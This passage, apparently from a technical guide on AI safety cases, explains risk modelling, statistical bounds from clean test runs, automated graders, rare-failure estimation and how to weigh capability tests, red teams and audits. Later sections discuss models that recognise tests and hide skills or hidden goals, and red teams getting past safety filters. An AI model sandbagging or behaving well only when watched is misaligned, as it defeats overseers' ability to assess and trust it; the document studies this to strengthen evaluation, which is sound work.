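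The factors of 54 and 19 both assume independence. If all three factors were high or low together, perhaps because they all depended on how capable the model really is, the 95th percentile would be 1,000 times the median, or 1 in 1,000. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent and that this is "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at evading detection.

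### Adapting PRA to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, put breadth ahead of precision. Their assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world, and areas of impact. For each item, they consider what harm would become possible if that item alone rose to its highest plausible level. They trace routes forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, as nuclear analysts do with event trees and fault trees respectively.

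The assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, from above 1 in 10 down to below 1 in a trillion, and in one of six severity bands. Wide bands avoid false precision where no failure data exist. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level, and the final report card gives the highest level found in each group. Taking the highest prevents minor scenarios from diluting a serious one, but it also hides how the risks from separate scenarios add up. Ten separate scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, have a combined probability of about 1 in 100, but the report card would show the same level for ten as for one.

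SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, produces estimates in dollars instead. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, using the method set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each necessary step of the attack, such as getting into the network or gaining higher privileges. The team first estimated a baseline without useful AI, from past incidents and expert review. Estimators then judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The team combined these estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, taking all the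 values in each run from a single estimator so that a pessimistic estimator's values for different steps stayed together.

In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. Those systems solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimates for an AI that could reliably solve every task on both benchmarks were considerably higher. These may be the better guide to the AI systems that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in 2026.

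Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other eight, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the role of five different experts. The language model also gave estimates for the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

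The human experts' distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of their results, as in the three-step example. Skew also affected the two risk models in which AI appeared to reduce the damage, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The language model's stated rationale was that current tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. But it had also replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from how the language model expressed its uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

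The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published further cyber models in 2026, including Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. In this scenario, the median estimate of the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. These figures assume that attackers have the capability, so an overall risk estimate would also need the probability that they get it. GovAI ran the survey as a pilot in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors.

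Even the baseline for such models is uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts current damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $100 billion would add 20% to the central estimate, 100% to the bottom of the interval and 10% to the top. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) also considers increases of $10 billion and $1 billion (2% and 0.2% of the central estimate). Nobody could detect changes that small in the yearly totals, so evidence that AI caused them would have to come from studying individual attacks.

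### The 2026 workshop

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They report no consensus on which methods meet that standard, or on whether event trees, fault trees or Bayesian networks best suit a given AI risk.

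The participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can represent more of the links between steps, but the number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten. Sceptics argued that with so little data, extra parameters give a false sense of accuracy. One response is to build several simple models on different assumptions and compare them. If their damage estimates differ but the same safeguard would prevent most of the damage in each, a developer can still prioritise that safeguard.

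Validation was harder because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, whereas insurers can check a flood model against flood records. The workshop's partial remedy was to test parts of a model. For example, a trial that measures how much AI helps novice hackers can check the estimate for one step of an attack. It does not test the other steps or the assumption that the model contains the right steps.

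### What carries over from reactors

The structure of nuclear risk assessment carries over well to AI. Drawing the route forces an assessor to state what must happen before harm occurs, and it can expose a missing safeguard before anyone has estimated a probability. Explicit probability distributions carry over too. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, which is difficult when one expert calls a risk "moderate" and another "serious".

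Failure data are much scarcer for AI than for nuclear plants. A nuclear analyst can look up how often pumps of a given type have failed, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and combine those rates. Records of past harm are also a poor guide to the largest scenarios. A 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, which would be some 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

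Reactors also have fewer ways to fail. A stuck valve has a limited number of effects, whereas people can put a general-purpose model to uses that no analyst has thought of. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current AI estimates are in effect lower bounds, because they add up only the scenarios that someone chose to model. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders do not improve, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

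Another difference is that AI safeguards face intelligent opponents. The *Reactor Safety Study* left sabotage out of its calculations, and its initiating events were mostly accidents. An attacker can look for the weakest safeguard and try again after each failure. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The number of attempts also depends on their results. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's method, objected that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if their losses rose. Multiplying four factors misses these reactions unless the estimators allow for them in each factor.

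Finally, a PRA assumes that the system stays much the same between assessments. Reactors change slowly, and an operator who replaces a pump can update the part of the analysis that covers it. A new AI model, however, can change the probability of every step at once. The workshop participants generally agreed that updates should not wait for a fixed date when there is new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack.

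### Where the result enters a safety case

Jackson and colleagues treat the output of a risk model as evidence within a safety case. Suppose a developer's top claim is that, over one year, the probability of misuse causing at least $1 billion in damage is below 1 in 10,000. The developer could argue for it from two subclaims:

- The routes in the PRA have a combined probability below 1 in 20,000.
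- All other routes have a combined probability below 1 in 20,000.

The PRA supports only the subclaim about the routes it contains, and only if certain side-claims hold. For example, the probabilities must apply to the deployed version of the system, and the calculation must account for dependence between the steps. The subclaim about other routes needs separate evidence, such as a systematic search for hazards by an outside team or a record of incidents with similar systems. If the developer leaves out that subclaim, it is assuming that the list of routes is complete.

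A lower bound is therefore more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. If the estimates are sound and the total risk from the listed routes exceeds the limit, the top claim is false. Even when that risk is below the limit, unlisted routes could raise the total above it.

Evidence can also pass from the safety case to the PRA. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, which gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor could use that rate as partial evidence for one step of a misuse route, after judging how closely the test resembled real use. Similarly, results showing that a model lacks a skill could justify a low probability for the step that needs it. Subclaim C2.1 of the UK template, that the system would not raise attackers to a higher skill level, would then appear in the PRA as a probability instead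 of a statement assumed to be true.

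## Getting failure probabilities from repeated tests

A risk model needs a probability for each safeguard and each step of an attack. A developer can estimate some of these by running the system many times and counting the failures. Often there are none, but the system could still fail in use. The developer can calculate how high the failure rate might be from the number of runs, but only if the runs meet certain conditions.

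### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes n runs without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln(0.01) is about −4.6.

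*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes such a test for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000, and 4,603 demands without a failure give a 99% bound at that level. (The 4,602 in Bishop and colleagues' example comes from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely.) If the software fails on one demand, the same bound requires 6,636 demands in total.

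*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to collections of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest collection in the review has 2,100 prompts, and a clean record on it lowers the bound to 1 in 701. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of a clean record on the 520 prompts, so passing that test is weak evidence of a rate that low.

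### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an assessor with no prior knowledge should conclude when software has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of running for another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the scale of the airliner requirement, the assessor would need to have already seen a billion, or about 114,000 years.

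Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach this level, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

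Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

AI models partly fit this exception because a developer can run many copies at once. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence takes 3 billion runs without a failure, or about 35 days at 1,000 runs a second. But a person judging one answer a minute would need about 5,700 years to check them all. The developer would have to use an automated grader, whose own error rate would probably be far higher than one in a billion.

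### Four conditions, and an objection

The zero-failure calculation requires independent runs drawn from the operational profile, a system that does not change, and a reliable judge of failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that software rarely meets these conditions and that many published failure rates deserve no confidence. It gives the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If the program starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing and then fails on the next leap day.

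Their example shows what happens when tests leave out part of the operational profile, but testing may still give failure rates for some software. The reactor's owner had a simulator that produced representative demands, and everyone involved agreed that testers could tell a correct response from a failure. Real demands on the reactor were also rare enough to treat as independent. Each of these conditions is hard to meet in AI evaluations.

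### Prompts from real use and prompts from attackers

The reactor's testers drew each demand in two stages, first choosing a type of accident according to how likely it was, then choosing details such as the size and position of a broken pipe. An AI developer could similarly sample requests from the logs of a limited release.

Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote to provoke a failure. If a model fails on 5 of 500 such prompts, its failure rate on that collection is 1%, but its rate in real use could be much higher or lower. Developers can correct for this by weighting the results if they know how common each type of request is in real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are attacks, and the model passes 3,000 ordinary requests and 300 attacks without a failure. With 95% confidence for each, the failure rate is at most 0.1% on ordinary requests and 1% on attacks. The upper bound for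 real use is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.11%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined bound is at least 90%.

Weighting fails once attackers adapt, because there is no fixed operational profile to sample from. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can repeat it and publish it, and the failure rate among attacks could then rise from below 1% to nearly 100% without any change to the model.

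A developer can still make a narrower claim, such as that a team of a given skill level has less than a 5% chance of breaking the safeguards in 40 hours. Each team's whole effort then counts as one run, however many prompts the team tries. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 60 such teams to try and all of them to fail.

### Model updates

RobotCorp would have to validate its agent again after moving to a later model. Daniels and Tudor apply the same rule to any software change, so strictly speaking, the count of clean runs resets to zero even if a developer only retrains a model to resist one attack.

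Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the same test after a system fails and is changed can be too lenient, because it ignores the earlier failure. A developer who keeps changing and retesting a system will also pass eventually by luck. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test. If a developer tests 69 versions that are all this bad, there is a 50% chance that at least one passes.

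Littlewood and Wright propose keeping the test record from before the repair and assuming that the repair made no difference. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system must handle 5,635 more demands without failing. If it comes on demand 4,602, the system must handle only 2,033 more, which is fewer than the original test required.

They therefore prefer to state the requirement as a prediction. A 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure also requires 4,602 failure-free demands at first. After one failure the total rises to 9,229, so the second test is always longer than the first. Even this rule assumes that the repair did not make the system worse. For an AI model, the developer also needs new prompts, because a model retrained on the old ones may have learned to handle only those.

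### Clustered questions

Suppose a developer runs 30 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If all 3,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 0.1%. But a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so the repeats add little information about other prompts. The test samples only 30 prompts, so the model could still fail on up to about 10% of the prompts in real use.

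Failures do cluster in this way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test in which several models answered each prompt three times. 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures, and a small number of pairs produced most of the failures. Repeats are still useful for classifying a single prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from one answer by Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict over 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts.

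When a test does find failures, clustering widens the error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) draws on work in economics about when to adjust standard errors for clusters. A common approximation is:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. Suppose the developer sees 60 failures in the 3,000 runs, a rate of 2%. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval from 1.5% to 2.5%. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent runs, and the interval widens to about 0.3% to 3.7%.

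If no run fails, the correlation between runs can't be estimated, because every run has the same result. The cautious choice is then to count clusters rather than individual runs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tests an automated evaluator for false positives. It found none in 20 components and reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Dividing the same data into 54 finer units lowers the limit to 5.4%, but the paper bases its verdict on the 20 components.

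Published results often leave unclear what counts as one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares cases in which AI developers reported zero or nearly zero successes on a test. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent runs in the 3/n formula. A reported "0%" without a number of runs gives no bound, and it may be rounded.

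### Automated graders

Language models now grade many evaluations. A grader can miss a real failure or flag a harmless answer. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a formula that connects the rate of flags to the true failure rate:

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags.

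If a grader misses half of all failures and never flags a harmless answer (TPR = 0.5, FPR = 0), the flagged rate is half the true failure rate. If such a grader flags nothing in 300 runs, the flagged rate is below about 1%, so the bound on the true failure rate is about 2%.

The developer has to estimate TPR from answers that people have also judged, and that estimate is uncertain too. If the grader catches 10 of 20 known failures, the 95% interval for TPR runs from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound after 300 clean runs would be 3.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offer ways to correct a large set of automated verdicts. The second paper's method combines them with a small set of human verdicts.

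Finding those 20 examples is hard when failures are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is a failure, a random sample of 1,000 answers will probably contain none. Developers may have to produce failures deliberately, and these may be easier for a grader to detect than failures that occur naturally.

False positives matter less in a small test because people can check the flags. But in a test of 3 billion runs, a grader that flags 1% of harmless answers would produce 30 million flags.

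### Adding prior confidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, for example from its design or earlier versions. Bayes' rule can combine this knowledge with the test results, but the assessor must first assign a prior probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify all of these probabilities.

Conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the worst-case bound for the next use, requires an assessor to state only one or two beliefs, then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which an assessor is 75% confident, before testing, that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 100,000, when the safety case requires only 1 in 10,000.

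Call the initial confidence θ, the stricter figure ε and the required figure b. The worst case puts the probability θ exactly at ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a system is unacceptable but least likely to reveal it. After n clean and independent runs, Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The table shows the result for ε = 0.00001 and b = 0.0001.

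| Clean runs | Confidence if θ = 75% | Confidence if θ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 86% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 98.9% |

With θ at 75%, reaching 95% confidence takes about 20,500 runs without a failure. The rule of three requires about 30,000, so the prior reduces the testing needed by almost a third. With θ at 50%, it takes about 32,700 runs, so the prior doesn't reduce the testing needed.

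The choice of prior can matter far more than this. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, return to the requirement of a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, for which a uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands. When they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million and below 1 in 10,000, and assume the worst about the rest, the number of failure-free demands needed rises to 46,861. Most of the apparent strength of the shorter test came from details of the prior that an assessor might not be able to defend.

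Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for how much confidence a developer's history can justify. If n earlier products all met the target, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the probability that the next one meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Two successes give 75%, the figure in the example, and five give 86%. The formula assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model with new capabilities. It also assumes the developer knows that the earlier products met the target, and establishing that for a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take a very long record of use.

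Salako and Zhao also allow for doubt about the tests. A system may have a long clean record because it is reliable, or because the test cases were too easy or the grader missed failures. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a system has no faults and thinks there is a 10% chance that the runs are positively correlated. In the worst case, confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure cannot exceed about 87.5%, however many clean runs there are.

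If a system is certain to have faults, as any large AI model presumably is, further clean runs eventually reduce confidence. A system that fails once in 100,000 runs would almost never complete 10 million without a failure, so a record that clean suggests a problem with the test. Checking the grader or finding new prompts is then more useful than adding runs.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

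A simple count records only whether each answer was a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given harmful behaviour. A model that nearly always refuses a prompt may still have a small chance of answering it. The chance that the model produces a specific harmful sentence can be calculated directly from the model's word-by-word probabilities, even if that chance is one in a million.

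The method then works in three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow one of the theory's standard distributions, the Gumbel.

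In an invented example, the top 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of three quarters. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 4.5 for 10,000 and 3.375 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1 in 2,400, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 came close to that.

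Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking Claude models for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of forecasts were too low. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was about a factor of 20, compared with more than 300 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

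These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers do not adapt. They depend on only ten scores, so a different test set can change them noticeably. The largest deployment in the experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of requests go beyond what the results support.

Importance sampling makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, and samples answers from that version. It weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful and their average weight is 1/2,000. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from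 the original model is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably contain no failures.

Each estimate applies to a single prompt, so calculating the system's failure rate requires averaging the estimates over the operational profile. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every type of harmful answer the original might give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the unsafe version rarely produces one of these types, a few answers can receive enormous weights and make the estimate unstable. If no answers of that type appear in the sample, the estimate is too low.

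Research on even rarer outputs has mostly used very small models, for which researchers can check estimates against the true probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes a model choose a particular word or word fragment. Methods that search for inputs triggering the output had lower average errors than a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity.

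In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu question that comparison. For probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, the search methods often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using the true probabilities, which an assessor of a real system would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each would give 1 in a billion. Their method was often more accurate than the earlier extrapolation method, which tended to overestimate but did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. For a safety case, an estimate that is too high is usually better than one that is too low.

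### Checklist for a failure rate

An evaluation gives a failure rate for real use only if the assessor can answer all of these questions. If the assessor can't, the evaluation may still be useful evidence for or against a claim.

1. What counts as one run and one failure, and how many of each were there?
2. Do the runs come from the operational profile, or do known weights correct for the difference? For attacks, the claim should name the attackers' skill, methods and time.
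3. Is the deployed system the version that the developer tested, including its instructions and safeguards? If the developer repaired it after a failure, the earlier results still count.
4. How many independent clusters do the runs form? With no failures, the cautious bound is 3 divided by the number of clusters.
5. What share of failures does the grader catch? If it flags nothing, divide the bound by that share, using the low end of its interval.
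6. Could the system have behaved differently because it recognised the test, or because the testers failed to bring out its full capability?
7. Does the figure depend on a prior or an extrapolation? Each assumption behind it belongs in the safety case as a side-claim.

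## Judging evidence that gives no failure rate

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case is not a sample of real use, so an assessor cannot get a failure rate from it by counting failures. The developer may have tested the model on hacking exercises, hired a red team, searched the model for hidden goals, or asked whether its own managers would withdraw a dangerous product. The assessor can still use such evidence by estimating its likelihood ratio.

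### What a clean capability test is worth

Suppose a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has it. A test for the capability finds nothing in 98% of models that lack it and in 30% of models that have it. The table applies these figures to 1,000 imaginary models.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
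|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 800 |
| Test finds nothing | 60 | 784 |
| Test finds the capability | 140 | 16 |

The test finds nothing in 844 models, and 60 of these have the capability. A model with a clean result therefore has a 60/844, or about 7%, chance of having the capability. If better elicitation lowers the miss rate from 30% to 5%, the test misses only 10 models with the capability, and the chance falls to 10/794, or about 1.3%.

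Odds give the same answer more quickly:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that the capability is absent are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.98/0.30, or 3.3, with the weaker test and 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, with the better one. A clean result therefore raises the odds to 13 to 1 with the weaker test and 78 to 1 with the better one.

The value of a clean result depends mostly on the test's miss rate. If the weaker test raised false alarms for 10% of harmless models instead of 2%, its likelihood ratio would fall only from 3.3 to 3.0. The prior also matters, because if the developer had trained the model heavily on hacking, the assessor might start at 60%, and a clean result on even the better test would leave a 7% chance that the capability was present.

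A single test can't support very high confidence that a model lacks a capability. Lowering the probability that the model has it from 20% to 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 250, so the test must miss the capability in at most 0.4% of capable models. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require testers to find the capability in about 760 capable models without missing one, and no developer has that many different models to practise on.

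### How much the evidence added

High confidence after a test may only show that the assessor was confident before it. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend confirmation measures, which compare confidence before and after the evidence. They give two, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Ellery Eells. Bloomfield and Rushby use a third, from the statistician I. J. Good, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

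Eells = P(C | E) − P(C)

Keynes = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Let C be the claim that the capability is absent, and E the clean test result. With natural logarithms, the two tests score as follows:

| Measure | Test that misses 30% | Test that misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Eells | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Keynes | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Good | 1.18 | 2.98 |

Good's measure depends only on how well the test separates capable models from harmless ones, while the other two also depend on the assessor's prior confidence in the claim. If that confidence had been 99%, the weaker test would have added only 0.7 percentage points, but its score on Good's measure would still be 1.18. Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has set a sufficient score, and suggest that the threshold would depend on how dangerous the system is.

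Bloomfield and Rushby use these measures to check that the evidence discriminates, then carry the ordinary posterior into the rest of the calculation. They separate a measured claim, such as "the model scored below the apprentice level", from the useful claim that the model lacks an apprentice's skill:

confidence in useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in side-claim

If the first factor is 0.93 and the assessor is 90% confident that the tasks resemble real attacks, confidence in the useful claim is 0.84. The assessor must not count the same doubt twice. If the miss rate already allows for tasks that are unlike real attacks, the side-claim should not allow for them again.

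A second test adds most when it differs from the first. Barrett and colleagues express this with a formula:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The right-hand side is large when, given the first result, the second is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the weaker test has left a 7.1% chance that the capability is present. If repeating the same method would miss 95% of the capable models that passed the first test, a second clean result lowers the chance only to 6.9%. A clean result from a new method that misses 30% of those models lowers it to 2.3%.

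### Failed elicitation

A developer can estimate a miss rate by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then counting how often testers without the password fail to find the skill. The estimate applies to other models only if their skills are about as hard to bring out.

Letting a model work longer can be enough to change a test result. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2026, describes a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within this limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

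AISI limits how many tokens models can use so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this limit and its simple agent software understate what models can do. On longer exercises it allows up to 100 million tokens, and expects that a higher limit would improve results further. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit. A miss rate measured on last year's models could therefore be too low for this year's, even if the test has not changed.

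An attacker may also be more patient than the testers. If the safety case describes an attacker with $1,000 and several weeks, as the UK template does, the testers should have at least that much money and time. If they fail with less, their failure is evidence only about attackers who would stop at the same point.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might hide a skill during the test, or behave well only while testers are watching. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe listed this "evaluation awareness" among their concerns about benchmark data.

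Even a small chance that a model recognises a good test weakens the evidence from it. Suppose a capable model has a 10% chance of recognising the better test and hiding its skill completely. The miss rate rises from 5% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%, and the chance that the capability is present despite a clean result rises from 1.3% to 3.6%. Perfect elicitation in the other 90% of cases would lower that chance only to 2.5%.

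Recognition weakens tests for hidden goals even more, because a model with a harmful goal can pass by behaving normally. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance that a model has such a goal, and a harmless model passes the test 99% of the time. A model with the goal recognises the test 80% of the time and passes, and it passes half the time otherwise. Its overall pass rate is 90%, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is only 1.1, and a pass lowers the assessor's estimate from 10% to 9.2%.

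Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by building it from real user sessions. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Such remarks are good evidence that the test is compromised, but their absence is weak evidence that it is sound, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

### Red teams, audits and interpretability

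A red team that gets past a safeguard disproves the claim that nobody can. If the team fails, the value of the result depends on how often a team with the same skill, time and access would find a weakness that exists. The developer can estimate this by planting weaknesses and counting how many the team finds. A team that finds six out of ten misses 40%, so its failure to find anything has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5 in favor of there being no weakness.

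The same approach works for audits that look for hidden goals. In an invented example, a developer trains 20 models to have a hidden goal and 20 similar models without one, then gives them all to auditors who don't know which are which. The auditors find the goal in 15 models from the first group and wrongly report one in 1 model from the second. A clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. But with only 20 models in the first group, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 49%, so the ratio could be from about 2 to 11. Goals that arise by accident in ordinary training may also be harder to find than planted ones.

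Interpretability research looks for evidence inside the model instead of in its answers. Suppose researchers find a pattern of internal activity that occurs in 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. If 1% of answers are deceptive, an answer with the pattern has a 15% chance of being deceptive, and an answer without it has a 0.1% chance. Both figures assume that the researchers' examples cover every type of deception the model might use. A new type might not produce the pattern, and without examples of it the researchers couldn't estimate how often they miss it.

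### How quickly inability evidence expires

AISI tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control machinery. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a model completed The Last Ones for the first time in April 2026.

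| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
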